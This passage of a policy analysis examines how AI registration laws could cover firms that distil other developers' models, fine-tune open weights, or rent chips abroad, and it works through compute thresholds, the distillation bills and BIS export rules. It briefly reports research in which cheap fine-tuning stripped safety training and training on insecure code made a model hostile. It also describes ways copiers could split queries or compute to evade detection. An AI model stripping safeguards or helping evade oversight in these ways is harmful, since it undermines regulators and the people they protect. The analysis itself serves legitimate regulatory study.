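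The most useful evidence comes from Z.AI, which by November 2026 had fallen behind schedule on its next large model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, distillation mattered to Z.AI's progress, but the claim rests on one anonymous source. That same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and said that a new design let it match models about three times its size. If that is true, engineering explains some of the progress too.

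The published numbers are weaker evidence in DeepSeek's case. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it took from its own R1, so they could explain a few skills but hardly the whole model. DeepSeek may have collected more from Claude undetected, or from other companies' models. Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

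Distillation therefore probably reduces how far these companies lag behind the leaders, but doesn't replace large-scale training. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and training a model that size takes a great deal of computing wherever its training examples come from. Some of the accused companies may cross New York's threshold on their own, but smaller firms that use distillation are harder to cover.

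### Why firm C escapes, and why counting more compute does not help

C, the example firm that copied another developer's model, does not have to register in New York because the law counts C's own 3 × 10^24 operations and not the teacher model's.

One remedy is to count the computing that produced the training data as well. The EU's AI Act points this way, since its preamble includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow it at least in part. (A drafter should check how they treat data that another company generated.)

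The largest disclosed campaign shows how little this would add. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that the teacher used a trillion weights for each one. As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes two operations per weight:

151 million × 2,000 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

Training a student of the same size once on all that text would take about three times as much computation as generating it, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24. That is a little over 2 percent of the threshold. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the total would be about a quarter of the threshold. Adding the 6 × 10^23 operations used to generate the text to C's own total gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

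C would also struggle to calculate the total, because only the teacher's developer knows how much computing each answer took. Counting the computing used to generate data is still worthwhile when a laboratory writes training text with its own large models, because it uses more computing and has the records in one place. To cover C, though, the law has to take account of the 10^26 or more operations used to train the teacher.

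### New York's deleted clause

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model if its own computing cost passed $5 million. The second definition is a lineage clause, because it covers a model based on the model it came from.

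The price of renting chips would have decided whether C's model passed $5 million. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so C's training would take 2.1 million chip-hours. That would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour and $5.3 million at $2.50, so the clause would apply only at the higher price. The bill required developers to count only the final run and to use average published US cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", so C's own assessment would have determined whether the clause applied.

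Even at the higher price, C would have owed nothing. The bill's duties applied only to a large developer, one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. C would have needed about 20 distilled models to reach that. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that the high cost threshold narrowed the clause's reach. In practice it would mostly have covered smaller versions of models by developers who were in the law anyway. The 2026 rewrite that removed the clause therefore lost less than the deletion suggests. (The bill had no register either, so the clause never decided who had to file.)

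A drafter who wants to revive it should change more than the dollar figures. The bill defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", a phrase that covers training on a teacher's answers but probably not using the teacher to grade the student's answers. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, but developers of closed models often keep model sizes secret. The clause covered a copy of a frontier model but not a copy of that copy, because the teacher itself had to exceed 10^26 training operations.

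A better clause would cover training on a frontier model's outputs by any method, directly or through another model, and would impose a duty on developers of C's size. Without a minimum, it would also cover a small company that trained a customer-service program on a few thousand purchased answers. The minimum could perhaps be set by the number of outputs or the cost of training. The developer knows both figures and could certify them when it files. If an official later found internal messages contradicting the certificate, the official could punish the false statement without having to prove anything about the model.

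### Proving that one model came from another

When a developer denies copying, enforcing a lineage clause depends on the evidence available. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and measures how often their outputs agree, compared with pairs known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those the test flagged did derive from the suspected parent, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants.

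Those descendants were mostly fine-tuned copies that started from the parent's weights. A distilled model can start from completely different weights, so it has less in common with its teacher, and the error rates are probably higher.

Another method looks at writing style. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), who work for Copyleaks, which sells detection software, trained three classifiers to recognise text from four families of models. They accepted a match only when all three agreed, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent. Copyleaks then reported that 74.2 percent of the DeepSeek R1 texts it tested matched OpenAI's style.

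The low error rate is how often the classifiers named the wrong author for text whose author was known, and it does not show how often a similar style means that one developer copied another. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by an OpenAI model, yet the same method matched phi-4 to none of the known families in 99.3 percent of cases, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training.

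Developers also train on other models' outputs unintentionally, because the web text they use includes enormous amounts of ChatGPT output. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that it had not included them deliberately. Outside testers cannot easily tell from the finished model whether such training was accidental or deliberate, and a clause covering any training on another model's outputs would cover nearly every developer.

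Even a good test is a poor way to search for copiers. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of independent models, and an office runs it on 2,000 small firms, ten of which have copied. It would flag eight or nine copiers and about 20 innocent firms. The office should therefore use such tests to check firms it already suspects. Records are better evidence of purpose, because the teacher model's logs show who asked for what and the student model's training files show how the developer used the answers.

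### Testing the finished model instead

Under a capability test, regulators don't need to determine whether a model was distilled from another. A developer must register if its model can do something dangerous, whether the developer copied the skill from another model or discovered a cheap way to teach it, because regulators would want to know about both.

Officials can run such tests without the developer's help once a model is on sale or available to download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, did this in 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. An office could test popular models each quarter and write to any developer whose model scored above a published level. C has customers, so the office could find it.

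As with any capability trigger, C would register only after release. A test can also overrate a copy, because student models do best on questions like the ones they trained on, and a developer that distils to impress customers will probably include questions like those in well-known benchmarks. The office should keep some of its test questions private and change them often.

### Asking the teacher's provider to report

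The company whose model is being copied can often detect the copying before the student model exists. Tens of thousands of similar questions about the same narrow skill, sent by accounts acting together, look suspicious even when no single question does. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

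A reporting duty would work like the supplier duties on sellers of DNA. The provider would tell the office when it had good reason to suspect large-scale copying, and would report the volume, the skills involved and any company it had identified. New York's original bill had a similar rule, though it didn't mention distillation. It required large developers to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" within 72 hours if the incident gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. California's list of reportable incidents doesn't include unauthorized use.

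Officials would not learn about copying from open-weight models through this duty, since the student's developer can run the teacher on its own machines. A careful firm could also divide its questions among providers. Two hundred thousand exchanges with each of four companies would look like ordinary business to each one, and the office would see the total only if it could combine their data.

Providers would often be reporting their competitors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, so a report alone should not put anyone on the register. It should let the office ask the named company whether it trained on the provider's outputs and require a signed answer. Anthropic already shares some of this information with other laboratories and the authorities, but it does so voluntarily, so officials learn only what it chooses to disclose.

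### The two distillation bills

Congress is considering two bills that would punish foreign actors for copying AI models through distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced S. 5252 on August 5, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

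The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. Commerce would publish their names and add them to the Entity List, along with any subsidiaries in which they own at least 50 percent. The President would also have to freeze their American assets, unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

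The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) gives officials more discretion, at least as Huizenga introduced it. A committee would vote on whether to add a company to the Entity List, and the President could choose whether to impose sanctions. Both bills let the owners of copied models decide whether to share what they know.

Neither bill would apply to C if it were an American firm, because both cover only foreign persons, and a company located in the United States does not count as one. They also protect only closed models, so a foreign firm could distil an American open-weight model without breaking either. A state could still use the federal list by requiring any listed company that offers a model there to register, regardless of its compute.

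The bills define an attack broadly enough to cover anyone who extracts a model's abilities to train another model in breach of terms that specifically forbid this, even if they opened the account honestly. A university in Toronto that trained a small research model on 5,000 answers from Claude could fit the definition, and the Senate text has no minimum size. Once officials had identified the university, they would have to put it on the Entity List.

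Critics of the House bill want Congress to narrow it. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports acting against large-scale copying but asks for changes that would protect legitimate research. Terms of service are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time, and 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The article also reports a complaint that officials could publicly name a company based on an AI developer's word, without an independent check or a public summary of the evidence.

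The bills let officials infer the purpose of the questioning from its volume and pattern, its concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and how closely it matched the timetable of another model's development. This list is worth borrowing for the lineage clause of a registration law, where it could determine when an office may demand a company's training records. A mistaken inference would then mean some paperwork for an innocent firm, whereas under the Senate bill it could cut off a foreign company's access to American chips.

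## Covering firms that fine-tune other developers' models

The origin of a fine-tuned model is easier to establish than that of a distilled model, because fine-tuning starts from another developer's weights and the maker often says which ones. Fine-tuned models are difficult for a register to cover because a very large number of people fine-tune models, and most of them change the models very little.

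### What these firms do

A typical fine-tuning firm trains a general model on examples from one line of work, such as insurance claims or radiology reports, and sells the result. It may download an open-weight model and train it on rented chips, or send its examples to the original developer, which trains a private version and keeps the weights.

The computing is cheap. Suppose a firm trains a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of examples and goes through them three times. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

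6 × 70 billion × 10 million × 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19

One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about nine hours, which costs less than $20 at $2 an hour. Collecting and checking the examples usually costs far more. Many firms leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on file that users load with the model, so a legal definition of modification should mention adapters.

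Fine-tuning other developers' models is common on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwa and Jon Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models there in 2025. In the same year, Alibaba said that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family alone. These totals include compressed copies, experiments and abandoned projects, so the number of firms selling a modified model is much smaller.

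### When a small change matters

A little fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with fine-tuning that cost less than 20 cents. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it, though less, so a firm can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same code but changed the requests to say it was for a security class. Training both versions took about the same number of operations each, so no compute threshold could have separated them.

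Adding a dangerous ability seems harder. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. But this was one test, by a company that wanted to release the model, and fine-tuning can add much ability in other fields, as it did for *s1* in competition mathematics.

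A compute threshold for modifiers can therefore cover a firm that trains a model enough to add abilities, but not one that weakens a safeguard using little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds that a threshold based on the amount of data has the same gap, and that a firm could stop just below either kind. The original developer is better placed to deal with weakened safeguards, because it can test before release how its model behaves when modified.

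### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's "provider", roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

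The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. A modified model usually has as many weights as the original, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

A firm that fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider if it adds more than 10^25 operations. If it adds fewer, it has no new duties. A firm that becomes a provider must document its own changes, but not the whole model, and publish a summary of the data it added. Because the original model is above the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

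If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 when it is an ordinary general-purpose model, for which the threshold is 10^23.

Firm D added 10^25 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26. If D knows the original figure, its threshold is 6.7 × 10^25 and it is not a provider. If D does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24, and D must notify the Commission as the provider of a systemic-risk model. The original developer knows the figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computing resources among the facts the developer must document for the authorities, but they are not on the list of what it must tell firms that build on its model. A drafter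 who borrows the one-third test should require developers to give those firms the figure.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects few modifiers to meet the one-third test for now. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not burden them unduly. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change that affects the one-third test.

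### Whose operations count

A law can count all the operations that went into a modified model, including the original developer's, or only those the modifier used. If the original developer's operations count, a student who spends $20 adapting a frontier model at home has a model above 10^26 operations and is covered. If only the modifier's own operations count, D and almost all other modifiers fall outside the law.

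New York combines the two approaches. Its total for the model includes later fine-tuning, but the developer must itself have used enough compute. The European Commission does something similar. A developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them toward the model's total, but in distillation it need not count the compute used to train the teacher model. The one-third test then determines whether a modifier is responsible for the resulting model.

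The two rules leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, and another firm adds 2.9 × 10^24, just under a third of that. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but apparently nobody has to notify, because the first developer never crossed it and the second firm is not a provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative.

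California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the version would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. The dollar threshold would have made no difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations took about 21 million H100 hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. It would have excluded firms only after the hourly price fell below about 48 cents.

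The table applies all four approaches to firms that modify a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first two approaches use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU column assumes that the modifier knows the original model's training compute.

| Operations added | Original compute inherited | Only own compute counts | EU one-third test | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 (a hobbyist) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
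| 10^25 (firm D) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

One drawback of using a fraction, shown in the third row, is that the allowance grows with the original model. A firm that trains its own model in Europe must notify the Commission once training exceeds 10^25 operations, but a firm that starts from the much more powerful model in that row can add more than six times that amount without becoming a provider.

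### A chain of modifiers

Several developers often modify the same open-weight model in turn. Suppose three unconnected firms do this to the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and each adds 9 × 10^24. Together they add 2.7 × 10^25, nearly as much as the original training run, but none becomes a provider because each is below the 10^25 threshold.

The guidelines do not specify whether "the original model" means the version that each firm started from. If it does, the result is worse, because every addition raises the next firm's allowance. If each firm adds just under a third, the total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 at each step and is almost ten times the original after eight steps.

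American laws have the same gap. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and two other firms add 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. None of the three has used 10^26 itself, so none is a frontier developer under New York law. When firms work together, officials can argue that they are one group, and the European Commission would usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. But people who improve each other's published models may never have spoken, and they have no plan to evade the rules.

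### Counting from the last registered version

One remedy is to add up the compute used in all modifications since anyone last registered a version of the model. In the European example, the second firm would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^25 and have to register its version, and the count would restart from there.

If compute is added up across developers, the duty to register falls on whoever crosses the threshold, however little they added. A student who spent $20 on fine-tuning could have to file the paperwork for a year of other people's training. A 2 percent exemption like the Seveso Directive's would prevent this. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, it would exempt anyone who added up to 2 × 10^23, and it would take more than 50 exempt modifiers in succession to cross the threshold. Modifiers would still need to keep a running total, and a single undocumented version would make it incomplete.

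### Testing whether the model changed

Officials could instead compare the modified model with the original. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, discuss two ways to do this. Testers can measure the change directly by comparing the two models' scores on different abilities or their answers to the same questions. They can also infer it from the compute and data used for the modification. The study was done for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the series it belongs to informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025).

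Of these remedies, only direct testing could detect the cheap changes in behaviour that Qi and Betley found. But a large change in behaviour may not be dangerous, since a model taught to reply in Estonian answers every question differently but is no more dangerous than before. The tests would therefore have to concentrate on dangerous abilities and on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They would also have to compare each model with the last registered version, or a firm could make a large change through a series of small ones that each pass.

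The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test for a developer's own models. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria. The bill also uses the phrase in its list of the training that counts towards 10^26 operations, where it makes little sense because releasing weights takes no training. A bill that covers both deployment changes and further training should use a separate term for each.

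### A short notice for firms that sell modified models

China already has a shorter procedure for services built on another company's model. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the company's app only calls a model that another company has filed, the company registers with a provincial office instead and must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the authorities had accepted full filings for 302 services. Provincial offices registered 105 apps during 2024.

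The full filing is closer to a licence than to registration, and much of the assessment concerns political content, so a drafter elsewhere would borrow only the two-level structure. Even that structure does not transfer directly to fine-tuning, because the shorter procedure is for apps that call a filed model without changing it, and a firm that retrains the model probably needs the full filing.

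American rules for money transmitters use another version of this idea, in which an agent does not have to register if a principal lists it. This would suit firms that fine-tune through the original developer's service. The developer holds the weights and knows its customers, so it could keep the list. (The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer made the modification.) With open-weight models, the developer usually has no dealings with the people who download them, so it could not keep a list. Firms that fine-tune those models would have to file with the office themselves.

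The notice could be one page giving the firm's name, a contact, the model it started from and the compute it added. If researchers found a flaw in a popular open-weight model, the office could warn every firm on file that sells a version of it. Officials could also use the notices to add up the compute used along a chain of modifications, so no modifier would have to calculate the total. Free versions in the middle of a chain would be missing from the notices, but each seller could at least name the version it started from.

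### The open-source objection

Open-source developers object that rules for modifiers are hardest to follow for people with the least money and no lawyers, while large companies can comply easily. A volunteer who adapts a model for a minority language cannot find out how its original developer trained it, and may stop publishing if a mistake on a form could lead to a fine. Making the original developer responsible for every derivative, as SB 1047 would partly have done, could also persuade companies to stop releasing weights.

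Requiring notice only from commercial sellers resolves most of this, if the law defines "commercial" carefully. The EU's guidelines are a useful example because they already define when an open-source release counts as monetised. A developer monetises its model if it charges for access, requires users to buy support, or hosts the model only on its own site alongside paid advertisements. Optional paid services do not count, and neither do transactions between very small businesses. Under these definitions, the volunteer with a free model would not have to file, while D, with $20 million in sales, would file a one-page notice.

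Under the exemption, someone who weakens a model's safeguards and posts the result anonymously for free would not have to register, even though that version could be more dangerous than anything D sells. But someone who publishes such a model on purpose is unlikely to register even if required to. Extending the duty to free models would mostly add volunteers to the register.

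## Covering developers that rent computing power abroad

Fine-tuning firms, distillers and frontier laboratories can all train on machines in another country, which creates two problems for a register. The law may not apply to a developer abroad, and officials may never find out about a training run, even if the law clearly covers the company. Current AI laws mostly deal with the first problem and leave officials to rely on what developers tell them.

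### Reaching a developer in another country

A law that covered only training on local machines would be very easy to avoid, so New York, the European Union and South Korea all cover foreign developers with users on their territory. F, the foreign developer that trained on machines in a third country, must register in New York because it sells there. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

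Laws are hard to enforce against a company with no local office, so some require the company to appoint a local representative. FinCEN requires this of foreign money transmitters. Under the EU AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative before it offers a general-purpose model there, unless the model is open-source and below the threshold for systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for officials, and must resign and tell them if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. New York asks developers for three contacts, but none of them is responsible for the developer's failures.

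South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative if they meet any one of three thresholds: total sales of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, AI service sales of 10 billion won (about $7 million) in that year, or a daily average of a million Korean users in its last three months. (These figures need checking against the current decree.) C, the firm that distilled its model and earns $600 million a year, would fall short of the first threshold but probably meet the second. If it served Koreans from abroad, officials in Seoul would have a name and address for a company that is on no American register. The law's weakness is its maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), which C earns in under 20 minutes.

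Laws that apply to developers with local users miss a foreign laboratory that keeps its model for its own use. A law can instead use the headquarters test from the US chip rules. That test would cover a New York company's foreign subsidiary that trained a model in Norway and sold it only in Asia, which New York's current wording might not cover.

| Connection | Used in | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
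| Local users or sales | New York, EU and South Korean AI laws | Foreign developers that sell there | Models that foreign developers use only internally |
| Headquarters of the developer or its parent | US chip export rules | Companies that train abroad or through subsidiaries | Companies founded or moved elsewhere |
| Supply of an input | US chip export rules | Data centres that need more American chips | Data centres with other suppliers |

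### Renting was not exporting

For many years US export controls did not apply to renting computing power. In 2009 BIS, the US export control office, advised that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully use the same chip in someone else's data centre. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, gives the example of iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that rented Nvidia A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips.

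The House of Representatives tried to change this in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some kinds of remote access under export control law. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) told cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions. The act was still a bill when the law firm Latham & Watkins analysed it in March.

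### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS then acted under its existing powers. Its rule regulates the shipment of the chips based on how the recipient will use them, without defining renting as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power that BIS also uses for exports. BIS decides each application case by case.

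The rule continues to apply after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks, then loses those customers and leases the chips to a company in Beijing. The operator now needs a licence, and so would a later owner who had no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster. The *de minimis* exemption does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

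Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS would struggle to collect a fine from an operator in Johor, but the threat of restrictions gives an operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips a strong reason to comply. The threat is much weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

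The rule has two large exemptions. One is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest things. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator has to judge whether the customer is really running a recommender system. The other exemption is from a second part of the rule, which requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that part if somebody files monthly reports on the shipments, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

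This rule requires a licence, not registration. The applicant is usually a chip seller or data centre operator, so the developer files nothing. Whether the rule applies depends on the developer's nationality, and a French or American company can rent any number of chips without anyone applying for a licence. An application would still give BIS a record that New York lacks, in which someone other than the developer reports who is about to use a great deal of computing power.

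### What 760 chips can do

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 is about 760 of them. Dividing the TPP by 16, the number of bits in each number the chips handle, gives their combined rated speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Chips in a real training run reach perhaps 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The time a run takes at the limit is its total operations divided by this speed.

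| Training run | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New York's threshold | 10^26 | about 10½ years |
| Firm F | 2 × 10^26 | about 21 years |
| Firm D's modification | 10^25 | about 13 months |
| Firm C | 3 × 10^24 | just under 4 months |
| A smaller distillation | 10^24 | about 39 days |

The limit is therefore low enough to affect anyone training a frontier model. F would need about 58,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, which is 76 times the limit. If F were a Chinese company, its supplier could not plausibly claim to have overlooked an order that large. If somebody applied, BIS would learn about the run before it began.

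C can finish training in less than four months while staying below the limit, so the rule would not reveal the training even if C were Chinese. The *s1* training run would take less than two minutes on 760 chips. Lowering the limit would hardly help, because although C would need a little over three years with 76 chips, a smaller distillation of 10^23 operations would take only 39 days.

The TPP limit also measures the wrong thing for a register. TPP describes how fast the chips are, while a training threshold counts how much work they do. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year can perform about 9 × 10^24 operations without passing the limit. One that rents 10,000 for a single hour easily passes it but performs only about 1.4 × 10^22, roughly a six-hundredth as many. BIS had a good reason to limit TPP, since an operator knows how many chips it has promised a customer before it knows how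 long the customer will stay. But a drafter who wants to find large training runs should count chip-hours, which the operator already records for billing.

### Renting from several operators

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three linked sites that each give a Chinese customer 6 million TPP provides 18 million in total and needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest. If the operator actually ran the three sites separately, each would be at half the limit.

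On that description, chips are counted per building, not per customer. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators would have 3,500 chips, more than four times the limit, yet each operator could reasonably conclude that it needed no licence. BIS might answer that the customer's software links the five sites, because the definition includes digital links. But the operators cannot see that software, and the rule depends on what they know. Export law does treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator that heard about the other four contracts would be in a weaker position.

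It is also unclear whether several customers at one site count together. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their 1,000 chips exceed the limit only if BIS adds them together. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding. A drafter should read the current text of section 744.24 before borrowing the threshold or the method.

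New York's threshold already counts a developer's total across all operators, but each operator would have records of only part of it.

### Training one model across many sites

Splitting a training run between operators helps a developer only if the split run still works. This used to be hard to achieve because the chips had to keep exchanging updates, and connections between distant sites are slow. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that each site can train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

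Large companies have trained models across sites for some time. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once. But OpenAI controlled the whole run and could arrange fast connections, so its example is weak evidence about what strangers' machines can do.

Better evidence comes from Prime Intellect, a start-up that in late 2024 trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s, which were spread over three continents and supplied by about 30 separate contributors. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of text. At six operations per weight for each token, the training took 6 × 10^22 operations, which is a fiftieth of C's run and about 1/1,700 of New York's threshold. The chips were still working about 83 percent of the time despite the slow connections between them.

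These results are now old, so they show the minimum that developers can do today. C would need far fewer contributors than Prime Intellect had, because two or three operators could each rent it a few hundred chips. F, by contrast, would have to rent from 77 unrelated data centres at once and keep them synchronised for 100 days to stay below the limit everywhere. Putting the contract in the name of a company with no visible Chinese parent would be much simpler.

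Newer methods make it easier to split training across sites. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt problems, and separate sites can do this without exchanging updates at every step. A developer could therefore do its initial training at one large site and much of the rest at many small ones.

### Asking the owners of the machines

The obvious way to find training runs is to require the owners of the computers to report them. The US government proposed this twice in 2024.

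In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report to BIS, within 15 days, any foreign customer's order that could be used to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that owned a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second at its rated speed. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the limit in the 2026 rule.

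BIS had not finished either rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirements. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021. The revocation did not affect that order, so the checks could probably return without a new law.

Even if it had been finalized, the January proposal would have covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. A Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them out would have had no obligations under it.

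Since then, BIS has put similar duties into individual licences. The Federal Register (2026) sets out conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, including that the buyer use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes security and reporting requirements in licences for some Middle Eastern countries. The law firm notes that these requirements resemble those in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Licence conditions can bind operators that no ordinary American statute would reach, but they vary by deal and the public rarely sees the details.

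Requiring operators to report large customers to the register could be simpler. An H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. If operators reported every customer that used more than that in a year, they would report C, which used 2.1 million hours, but not the fine-tuning firm that spends $20 on a training run. C could still divide its hours among four operators and stay below the line at each one, so the line would have to be set lower than the size of the run the drafter is concerned about.

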